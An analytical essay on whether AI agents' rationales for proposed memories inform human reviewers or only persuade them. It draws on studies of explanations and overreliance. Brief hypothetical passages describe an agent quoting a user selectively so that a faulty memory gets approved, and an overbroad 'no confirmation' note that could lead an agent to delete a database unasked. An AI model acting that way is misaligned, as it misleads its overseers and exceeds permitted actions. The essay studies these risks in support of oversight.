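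The lay participants still got more diagnoses right with the written explanation than with the bare prediction, because the AI was right five times out of six. The explanation raised their accuracy by 4.8 points over the bare prediction when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate system, the two effects would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 58%, and below that the explanation would lower accuracy overall. The break-even point would be higher if following wrong advice did more harm than ignoring right advice.

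Some of these differences are less certain than others. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help when compared directly. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was only narrowly significant (*p* = 0.035), and that result is based on two photographs per person, or at most about 310 decisions for each kind of help. The results section doesn't distinguish planned comparisons from those the researchers thought of later.

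Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among explanations they had rated poor. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the journal version, Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

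In one of the preprint's examples, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see. The mole may well have been lopsided, but that was too little evidence for melanoma, just as the agent's reason in the integration-test example was true but too weak to support its conclusion.

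### Whether expertise protects people

The physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases, drawn from a wide range of skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The estimated gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7 points), but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.268).

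When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. In Zewe's account, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against it, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of it. The physicians' accuracy started near 11.5%, so bad advice could not lower it much, and a physician who would have been wrong anyway scores no worse after adopting the AI's wrong diagnosis. A better test of resistance would measure how often physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis.

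The study also gave the same task to 320 medical students. More of them than of the physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct answers only on cases where the AI was correct. This comparison at least holds the task constant, but the definition also includes people who ignored the AI and failed the difficult cases on their own. Less skilled participants will therefore tend to look more deferential even if they are not. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had started out less accurate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, says the influence of explanations fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training, which is a more cautious reading than full immunity.

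With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08), even when the AI was wrong. They were better at knowing when they might be mistaken, but they made no more correct diagnoses than they did with the prediction alone. This awareness would be useful in a workflow that sends doubtful cases to a second person, but an approval screen with only two buttons gives reviewers no way to flag them.

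### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In the human-first version, participants diagnosed the photograph without it, then saw the output and could revise their answer. In the AI-first version, they saw the output with the photograph and made a first decision, then the researchers hid the output and asked them to reconsider.

The preprint's detailed results support a weaker claim than its abstract, which states that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. After the second round, accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders for lay people (*p* = 0.65) or physicians (*p* = 0.57). The share of deferential lay participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between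 participants. Among physicians, deference increased most with written explanations, by 19 points.

The evidence for an order effect is suggestive at best, and it depends on the same measure of deference, which doesn't separate copying the AI from lacking skill. Zewe's account of the journal version nonetheless says people tend to become more deferential when the explanation comes first, and it recommends having users state a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

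The design also makes the result hard to apply to approval screens. In the AI-first version, the output had disappeared by the time participants made their final decision, whereas a typical approval screen would keep the agent's rationale next to the button. That is closer to the first round of the AI-first version, where participants were more accurate than those working alone simply because the AI was usually right.

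### How firm the pattern is

Cohen and colleagues tested how different kinds of AI support affected people solving puzzles. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people who read the system's explanation rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the system's estimate of its chance of being right. The first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. In August 2026, they published a revision that kept the figures but reported that the differences in error recovery between the four kinds of support were not significant (*p* = 0.055). They now conclude that no kind of support works best everywhere.

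Even if the gap is real, it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because people who saw a low probability got a warning that a bare answer would not have given them.

In most of the experiments, reasons biased people's responses toward going along with the AI. This happened in Bansal and colleagues' tasks, in Marusich and colleagues' preregistered test, and among lay people judging moles. At MIT Solve, it happened only for certain recommendations. The physicians were the main exception, though a measure based on accuracy could easily have missed the effect in their case.

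It is harder to tell whether reasons affect discrimination, the ability to tell correct output from faulty output, because these studies report accuracy and agreement but not $d'$. The mole experiment suggests no change, and Marusich and colleagues' exploratory split is compatible with either no change or a loss. The data therefore don't establish that reasons make people worse at spotting errors. The practical concern remains, because reviewers who become more willing to approve proposals will approve more faulty ones even if their discrimination is unchanged.

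Explanations can improve accuracy, even though other experiments found no improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were slightly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (82.7% compared with 79.9%).

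## When a rationale informs and when it only persuades

A rationale informs if it helps the reviewer tell sound proposals from faulty ones. A rationale that moves the reviewer towards approving both by the same amount only persuades. In signal detection terms, informing raises $d'$, while persuading lowers $c$ and leaves $d'$ unchanged. Many rationales will do both, although the written explanations in the mole experiment seem to have done little except persuade.

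Under this definition, a true statement can still be mere persuasion. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

$\text{odds of soundness after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \dfrac{P(\text{rationale} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{rationale} \mid \text{faulty})}$

If the agent gives the same reason equally often for sound and faulty entries, the fraction is 1, and a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the reason. A reviewer who still becomes more willing to approve is responding to something else, perhaps just to the fact that a reason was given. A rationale can also help by directing the reviewer to evidence to check. The reviewer then learns mostly from the evidence, which the rationale made easier to find.

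### Reasons with nothing in them

The best-known evidence that empty reasons work comes from an experiment at a library photocopier. *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action* (Chanowitz, Langer and Blank, 1978), usually cited under Langer's name, reported this and other field experiments on whether people attend to the meaning of what others say to them. A researcher asked each of 120 people for permission to use the copier first. Some heard only the request, some also heard "because I'm in a rush", and some also heard "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing because it is true of anyone at a copier. The researcher wanted to copy either five pages (a small favor) or twenty (a large one).

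| Reason given | Agreed to small favor | Agreed to large favor | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% | 37.5% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% | 50% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% | 62.5% |

Popular accounts rely on the small-favor column, where the empty reason worked as well as the real one. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the figures in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). Each group in that column had only 15 or 16 people, so the 33-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. Across both sizes of favor, the gain is 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect. The idea that empty reasons work for small favors but not for large ones depends on a 33-point difference between the two gains, with a standard error of 19.

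Gelman looked for replications and found a 1985 paper by Folkes, who ran three more copier studies and did not reproduce the result. In one of them, people complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Folkes changed some of the wording and conditions, so these were not exact replications. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than popular accounts make.

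Approving a memory is only loosely comparable to letting someone go ahead at a copier, although it takes one click and may also feel like a small favor. The person at the copier has to wait immediately, while someone who approves a faulty memory is affected later, if at all. The copier request also had no right answer, so the experiment could measure how willing people were to agree, but not how well they could tell good requests from bad ones.

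Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on software. They asked 30 people to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch anyway. One group of ten saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

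Trust ratings were generally higher with either kind of explanation than with none. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people did in each of the other groups. This suggests that an explanation can lead people to set aside something they already know, but with ten people per group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The placebo did contain a promise that users would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to the word "because". An agent's rationale often includes a similar promise, such as "remembering this will save you time".

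Reasons can also make people trust a system less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to a human reader. Participants who got the weak explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. So whether an explanation persuades depends on its content. A plausible account is that people discount reasons that look odd and accept ones that look ordinary. Language models rarely write odd-looking reasons, and an ordinary-looking reason can accompany a faulty memory as easily as a sound one.

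### Length, fluency and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues separated persuasion from information more clearly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read language models' answers to test questions, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is persuasion in the sense defined above, although the study measured confidence rather than approval.

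The certainty of the wording also strongly affected people's confidence. Their confidence was lowest when the explanation included "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest when the model sounded certain. Such phrases could help a reviewer tell faulty entries from sound ones, provided that the agent hedges more often on the faulty ones. If it hedges at random, or never, its wording only makes the reviewer more or less likely to approve any entry, faulty or sound.

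Confidence also rose more than accuracy in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without the model's explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each phase, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Practice may account for some of the extra confidence, since the explanations came second.

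In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages, so that changes in confidence could be traced to a stage. The students first answered alone. They could then revise their answer after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
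| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Adding the explanation raised their confidence slightly, with no further gain in accuracy. Half of the explanations were heat maps, not text. Still, unearned confidence could matter in memory review even when it changes no immediate decision, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to open the original conversation.

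*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also includes a placebo control, but its judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for non-expert readers. They made 2,730 judgments about a program that forecasts a household's electricity use. Prose explanations of the forecasts did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues conclude from the placebo that the presence of text, not its content, raised the judges' reported confidence. The explanations also seemed to make the judges worse at flagging the program's output as unreliable when its inputs were abnormal.

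The effect on confidence varied. In the first task, the judges already had tables showing how each input had influenced the forecast and how accurate the program usually was. Adding prose did not significantly change their average confidence, which went from 3.81 to 3.92 (*p* = 0.62). The two models acting as judges had also written the explanations. The study therefore provides little evidence about human reviewers, but it gives a reason to test any setup where a second model screens an agent's proposals after reading its rationales.

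### When checking is worth the effort

A reviewer who accepts a reason without checking it may be using their time sensibly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice between two strategies. A person can engage with the task, by doing it alone or by verifying the AI's answer, or can rely on the AI with almost no effort. Engaging takes more effort but catches errors. People weigh the effort against the benefits, though not necessarily consciously, and an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes engaging easy enough to be worthwhile.

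Vasconcelos and colleagues do not write this as a formula, but a simple version for memory is easy to construct. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is faulty, *L* the time lost if a faulty entry enters the store, and *v* the time it takes to check. If a check always reveals the fault, it is worthwhile when

$qL > v$

Suppose a faulty entry eventually wastes 30 minutes. If one proposal in five is faulty, a check is worth up to six minutes. If only one in fifty is faulty, it is worth up to 36 seconds. Reading the user's original sentence takes about five seconds if it is already on the screen, so doing so is worthwhile in both cases. Searching yesterday's conversations for that sentence might take two minutes, which is worthwhile only in the first case.

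The reviewer has to guess *q* and *L*. A fluent rationale may lower the guess at *q* without lowering the true value, so that checking looks unnecessary. A delay before the harm appears may also lower the guess at *L*. An informative rationale can instead lower *v*, so that checking takes less effort. Both kinds of rationale make the decision feel easier, but only the informative kind helps the reviewer catch a fault.

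Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants saw mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was reachable, and received suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They first practiced with feedback, then did the test mazes without it. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

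In the first study, the highlighted path did not detectably change overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance, and overall accuracy rose in an unplanned analysis. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which described the same route but required participants to trace it step by step. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path, and no lower than with the suggested exit alone. Maze directions are very different from an argument for saving a note, but the comparison shows that a reason can contain everything needed to expose an error and still not help because checking it takes too much work.

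In the third study, the researchers made the AI's errors as obvious as they could by turning the rest of its path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, though that is a very small group. The software could color the path only because it could detect where the AI had gone wrong. A memory system that detected its faulty proposals as reliably could withhold them instead of asking anyone to review them.

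The last two studies concerned benefits. Participants overrelied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents than when it was one cent. Explanations were worth more money to people when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

These results support the cost-benefit account for tasks in which an explanation of a wrong answer shows the error. The agent's rationale for the entry about integration tests did not show the error, because it left out the words "this once".

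### Reasons a person can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. By improvement they mean "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Their evidence includes a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies, which they classify by whether the explanation allowed verification. It did in five, including the maze experiments, and all five produced complementary performance. None of the other 24 clearly did. Twenty-one did not produce it, and in the remaining three, people did as well without explanations.

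Fok and Weld drew this very neat division themselves, after the results had been published. Anyone who knows that an explanation helped will find it easier to see how it allowed verification, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it. Their examples are more convincing because they show in advance what a reader could and could not check.

Suppose an AI system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. A reader who looks at that sentence knows the answer is right. Suppose the system also calls a film review positive and highlights its first lines, which praise the special effects. The reviewer later complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted text settles the question only in the first example. In the film review, it is accurate and relevant but misleading, much like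 "You asked me to skip them today".

Verification can also work in only one direction. An illegal path through a maze shows that the AI's route is wrong, but not that there is no route. Fok and Weld expect a path to one exit to be of little use for deciding which of three exits is nearest, because the reader has to compare all three. Entries about preferences are similar. If a developer asked to skip integration tests "this once", that sentence is enough to undermine the claim that they prefer to skip them, but a single request without those words doesn't establish the preference, since people make one-off requests without saying so. A reviewer might need to see what the developer did on several other occasions to confirm it.

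Complementary performance is also a demanding standard for memory review if it is measured only by the number of correct decisions. If 95 of 100 proposals are sound, a reviewer who approves 90 of the sound ones and rejects four of the five faulty ones makes 94 correct decisions. Approving everything would make 95. An explanation that led to the reviewer's decisions would therefore fail the standard, but it would still be worth having if storing a faulty entry does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

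In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims with help from either a language model's explanations or passages found by a search engine. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong, and the researchers concluded that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages. Newer models probably give fewer wrong explanations, but the finding is about how people respond to wrong ones, which may be harder to recognize when they come from a better model.

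Readers who can see the evidence still have to know what it implies. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI system suggested a profession, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. They then examined 14 biographies that the system got wrong.

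People who saw the highlights followed the wrong suggestion less often for easy biographies. The advantage shrank as the biographies became harder and may have reversed for the hardest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have a good idea of the answer can use the highlights to see where the system went wrong, while people who are unsure have nothing to compare them with.

The evidence that the effect changes with difficulty is modest. The change was barely significant for agreement with wrong suggestions (*p* = 0.039) and not significant for accuracy (*p* = 0.118). The study also analyzed only wrong suggestions. If highlights had made people more skeptical of every suggestion on easy biographies, the result would have been the same, so the result shows a change in *F* but not necessarily better discrimination between right and wrong suggestions.

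This seems to contradict the maze studies, in which explanations helped with hard tasks but not easy ones. However, "hard" has a different meaning in each case, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone who does it will find the answer. An ambiguous biography takes no more work than any other, and extra work may not help.

If a proposed memory leaves out that the user said "this once," someone with access to the conversation can look it up, and a good rationale could make the omission much easier to catch. It is harder to check whether "User prefers concise responses" holds for all subjects or only for questions about code. The reviewer may have to judge that from what they know about their own preferences, and when they are unsure, they may rely on a confident rationale instead.

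### An experiment in which explanations worked

The strongest result in favor of written reasons comes from the same paper as the puzzle experiment in which confidence rose but accuracy did not. In another study, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had already answered the questions, and the researchers again chose six it got right and four it got wrong. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. The other three groups also saw, respectively, an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation written by people with the help of a test preparation guide, or the model's estimate of how likely each option was to be right.

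| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Human-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The model alone would have scored 60%. Only the students who saw its explanations scored higher, and they both followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only persuaded them, they would have followed more of the right answers but corrected fewer of the wrong ones.

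Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, so they followed at most 52.5% of them. From the published figures, their $d'$ was therefore roughly 1.17 or higher. To match that, students who saw only the answers would have had to follow fewer than one in five of the wrong ones, while following 62.5% of the right ones. They corrected only 27.5% of the wrong answers, so they would also have had to reject many wrong answers and then pick another wrong option. That is possible but unlikely, so the students who saw explanations were probably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

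Each group had only 20 students, all from scientific and technical fields, who worked on a few difficult questions. No group took the test without AI help, so we don't know whether the students with explanations did better than they would have done alone. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for correction of wrong answers, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The gap in accuracy is probably too large to be due to chance, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

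Whether the result counts against Fok and Weld depends on what counts as verification. They classified the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' earlier LSAT experiment as not allowing verification. If that applies to LSAT explanations in general, their theory wrongly predicted that ChatGPT-5's would not help. But ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, not only to defend the one it chose, so students could compare the case for each option with the question's text. This resembles the maze with a path to all three exits, which Fok and Weld expected to work.

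The second reading reconciles the theory with the result, but it also shows how easily the theory can be made to fit a result that is already known. A fair test would have independent raters judge, before the experiment began, how easily readers could check each explanation. For now, the result suggests that a reason for one option may help less than an account of the alternatives. Agents that propose memories usually argue for one option, saving the entry.

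Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit from explanations in visual puzzles. One reason they suggest is that readers can compare an LSAT explanation directly with the question because both are in words, but they have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. The two studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

Memory review looks more like the LSAT in this respect, because the entry, the rationale and often the source are all text. But an LSAT question contains everything a person needs to find the answer, while a memory proposal often appears without the conversation behind it, which leaves the reviewer with nothing to check the rationale against.

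Even with the best explanations in the experiment, the students left more than half of ChatGPT-5's wrong answers uncorrected. They were paid for each correct answer and had no other work to do, so they had more reason to check carefully than a developer who sees a pending memory in the middle of a task.

### Two rationales for the same entry

The agent's rationale for the entry about integration tests could be "This will save you time" or "You wrote: 'skip the integration tests this once, staging is down'".

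Suppose an agent proposes 100 memories, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty, and it promises to save time in 60 of the sound proposals and 15 of the faulty ones. Of the 75 proposals with this promise, 80% are sound, the same as in the whole set, so the promise doesn't help reviewers tell sound proposals from faulty ones. If it makes them more willing to approve, it has only persuaded them.

Now suppose the agent always quotes the user's full sentence. Words such as "this once", "today" or "for now" appear in the quotations for two of the sound proposals and ten of the faulty ones. The chance that a proposal is sound, 80% before the reviewer reads the quotation, falls to 17% if it contains such words and rises to 89% if it doesn't. The quotation informs the reviewer in both cases, and checking it only requires reading a sentence.

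If the agent promised saved time only for entries that really would save time, the promise could help a reviewer reject notes that are accurate but useless, though not notes that misstate what the user wants. Because a rationale can inform reviewers about one kind of fault while only persuading them about another, evaluators should report test results for each kind separately.

The quotation can expose a missing qualifier, but it can't confirm a lasting preference, and ten of the 20 faulty proposals in the example contain no warning words. A busy reviewer might also see quotation marks, assume the evidence is sound and approve without reading further. The quotation would then work like a placebo. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with both placebo explanations and no explanation. For memory, a suitable placebo would be a quotation of similar length from an irrelevant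 part of the conversation. If reviewers approved as many faulty entries with the irrelevant quotation as with the real one, they would not be using the real quotation's content.

A quotation can also mislead, because the agent chooses which words to include. An agent that has mistaken an exception for a preference may quote only the part of a sentence that supports its reading, as in "You wrote: 'skip the integration tests'". The quotation would be accurate, quick to read, and probably more convincing than a promise to save time. Without the rest of the sentence, the reviewer couldn't tell that the proposed memory was wrong.

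## Whether these findings apply to memory approval

No published experiment appears to compare how many faulty memories people approve when they see the same proposed memories with and without the agent's rationale or summary. Research on agent memory is appearing quickly, so such an experiment may already exist or come out soon. Other measures are easier to find. In *What should AI forget?* (2026), for example, participants rate whether they could understand why the system did or did not save information. A persuasive rationale could raise that rating as easily as an informative one.

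Two studies come closer to memory approval because they observed people reviewing an AI system's proposed changes to a memory. Neither varied the reasons given for the changes, so the findings from other tasks apply to memory only by analogy.

### Studies of people reviewing memories

In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested SemanticCommit, a prototype editor that helps people update lists such as an agent's memories of its user. When the user adds new information, a language model highlights existing entries that may conflict with it, in red for direct conflicts and pink for doubtful ones. The model can also propose rewrites, which the user can keep, edit or undo. Hovering over a highlighted entry shows the model's reason for flagging it.

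These reasons can be informative. In one demonstration, the user adds a new interest in cryptocurrency to a student's memories, and the editor flags an entry about liking Warren Buffett's investment strategies. The reason is that Buffett avoids cryptocurrency, which the researchers had not known.

The study had twelve participants, all familiar with generative AI tools. Each updated one list of 30 items with SemanticCommit and another with ChatGPT Canvas, a document editor in which the user can ask a model for changes. One list described a game set on Mars, and the other was an agent's memory of a fictional South Korean student who wanted financial advice. Participants had 15 minutes per list to add three new pieces of information, changing only the existing entries that conflicted with the new information.

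All but one participant relied heavily on SemanticCommit's reasons to understand the conflicts. One said a reason had led them to reconsider part of the game's graphic design that they would otherwise have ignored. Four first skimmed the highlighted entries to dismiss those highlighted by mistake, so they weren't accepting every reason. Participants averaged 4 individual edits per task with SemanticCommit, compared with 0.65 with Canvas. They took about a minute and a half longer with SemanticCommit but did not report a significantly higher workload.

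Participants were less careful when the AI flagged nothing. Canvas failed to find any conflict in 18 cases, and participants accepted the result without further checks in nine of them. Five participants skipped parts of the list that SemanticCommit had not highlighted. Yet eight of the twelve had said they did not trust AI to make changes without checking them manually, so reviewers' descriptions of their own caution do not reliably predict how carefully they check.

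Everyone who used SemanticCommit could see its reasons, so the study cannot show what difference the reasons made. A task counted as a failure only if the participant ran out of time, so the completion rates don't show whether the updated lists were correct. The participants had no personal knowledge of the fictional student's preferences and no other work waiting. The published version, *Semantic Commit* (2025), also acknowledges that Canvas lacks SemanticCommit's structured list of memories, which could distort the comparison, and that participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

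In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary use. They had 132 people build two web applications with a coding agent, in two sessions each. A third of the participants used MemoSync, a system in which the agent proposes memories from the conversation and the user accepts, edits or dismisses them. For another third, the agent saved memories automatically. The rest used a text file that both they and the agent could edit.

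| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored text and what participants wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Score on the applications | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |

These differences in favor of MemoSync are statistically significant. However, its advantage over automatic memory in the first row was no longer significant when the researchers also counted whether each memory had the right scope (one session, one project or all of the user's work).

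Besides asking for approval, MemoSync lets users choose which memories the agent will read for each request, shows how the agent expects to use them, and checks afterwards whether it followed them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effects of these parts. The first row of the table has another weakness here, because it comes from participants' own ratings of the stored memories. If a rationale had persuaded someone to approve a faulty memory, they might well have rated that memory as a good match. The application scores avoid this problem, but they depend on many things besides the approval decisions.

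### The argument by analogy

Without a direct test, the reason to expect rationales to cause overreliance in memory review is an argument like this:

1. In several other tasks, people accepted more wrong AI output when it came with reasons.
2. A proposed memory is also AI output, and its rationale comes from the system that produced it.
3. The reviewer usually has little time and does not soon learn whether the decision was right.
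4. So rationales probably lead reviewers to approve more faulty memories too.

The first premise is true but has important exceptions. Of the tasks in these experiments, the screening at MIT Solve most resembles memory review, because screeners decided which submissions to let through. Reasons had a detectable effect there only when the advice was to reject a submission on subjective grounds, whereas an agent that proposes a memory is advising the reviewer to let it through.

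One possible explanation is that a single serious flaw can justify failing a submission, so a reason that identifies one may be enough to decide the verdict. A reason to pass a submission usually names a merit, but the submission may still have flaws elsewhere. If so, rationales for saving memories may have less influence than the mole experiment suggests, while rationales for removing them could have more. MemoSync, for instance, suggests retiring entries that look outdated or contradictory, and a mistaken reason there could lead the user to remove a sound memory.

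The second premise overlooks that participants in the other experiments knew what question they were answering, such as whether a mole was a melanoma. A reviewer who sees only the memory may not know what it is for, and may reject it just for that reason. A rationale could then make approval more accurate by explaining the memory's purpose.

A rationale that clarifies a memory's purpose could still let more faults through. In case A of the invented example, reviewers approved 68 of 80 sound proposals and 8 of 20 faulty ones. Suppose they rejected 8 of the sound proposals and 3 of the faulty ones only because the purpose was unclear, and would approve all of these after seeing a rationale. Discrimination would improve, with $d'$ rising from 1.29 to 1.52, because the rationale would reverse 8 of the 12 rejections of sound proposals but only 3 of the 12 rejections of faulty ones. But the number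 of faulty memories in the store would also rise, from 8 to 11. The objection about unclear purposes is a good reason to expect some benefit from rationales, but it doesn't refute the conclusion that reviewers would approve more faulty memories.

Reviewers can also edit a memory, whereas most of the experiments offered a choice between fixed answers. Editing helps only if the reviewer notices the fault and thinks it is worth fixing. In the MemoSync study, participants rated how well each stored memory matched what they wanted, and could type a correction if the match was imperfect. Nine people rated every memory as imperfect in all four sessions and never typed a correction. They were filling in a questionnaire rather than reviewing proposals, but reviewers could be just as reluctant to edit on an approval screen where accepting takes one click and editing means writing a sentence.

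The third premise has better support. Before building MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. Ten typically checked the agent's memory only when something went wrong, and eleven could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. One opened the stored list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which concerns AI companions, points out that users who can view a memory store see only its current contents, not what the system has discarded or whether it has reinforced an entry.

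MemoSync gives faster feedback by checking after each request whether the agent followed its memories. But this would not expose the faulty entry about integration tests, because if the agent read the entry and skipped the tests, the check would show that the memory had influenced the work, just as it would for a sound memory. The conclusion also doesn't depend entirely on missing feedback. Marusich and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after every case and still followed the AI more when it gave neutral explanations.

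Finally, reviewers may already approve so many proposals that a rationale can do little to raise the rate. If they approve 97% of faulty proposals, a rationale can add at most three percentage points. Review would then be stopping almost no faulty proposals, so a rationale that exposed faults could help much more than a persuasive one could hurt. There seem to be no published approval rates for proposed memories. MemoSync's users took an average of 25 control actions over four sessions, but that figure combines approvals with edits and other changes.

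### What the reviewer knows about different entries

How well the analogy holds also depends on the kind of memory the agent proposes. Reviewers should be hardest to mislead about their own preferences, because someone who reads "User prefers concise responses" usually knows whether it is true and can learn little about their own tastes from the agent's reason. In a week-long trial of MemoSync on real projects, one developer thought the system should store an explicit preference about naming style without asking for confirmation. In early tests of SemanticCommit, participants suggested they would trust an AI system less to change information they felt invested in.

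But a preference entry also implies something about when the preference applies, and an agent may apply it too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) simulates this problem. An agent asks for confirmation before a low-stakes operation, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The user objects with a remark such as "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent writes a note for later. The researchers then test the agent in high-stakes scenarios where inspecting the environment reveals a reason to ask the user before proceeding.

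Suppose a user had to approve the note "User does not want confirmation requests", with the rationale "You told me to stop asking". The user would recognize the remark and might still feel the irritation behind it, but they might not consider that the note would also apply when the agent is about to delete a customer database. A more useful rationale would include the original occasion, such as "You said this when I asked about deleting an old to-do file". This could help the user see that the note is too broad, even though it would add nothing new about their preferences.

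When a proposed memory is a fact about a project, the reviewer may not know whether it is true but can usually find out. One of MemoSync's sample memories is that a server runs on port 3001 during development. A developer might not remember the number or see why it is worth storing, and so might reject the memory if it came without a rationale. A rationale that says which configuration file contains the number makes the fact quick to check. One that only says "Using the wrong port will cause connection errors" explains why the fact matters but doesn't help the developer check it, because it would be equally true if the correct port were 3002.

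Even a correct fact can be saved with the wrong scope. In the MemoSync demonstration, the user keeps the port number for the current session only. A developer who confirms the number in the file still has to decide whether later sessions should rely on it, and a rationale about connection errors doesn't help with that decision.

The reviewer knows least about lessons that the agent draws from its own work. Suppose a build fails while the reviewer, a developer, is doing something else. The agent clears a cache and updates a library, and the build succeeds. It proposes the memory "Clear the cache when the build fails", with the rationale "This fixed the build today". The developer can see that the build now works, but the rationale may be their only account of what happened, and it leaves out the library update, which may have been what fixed the build.

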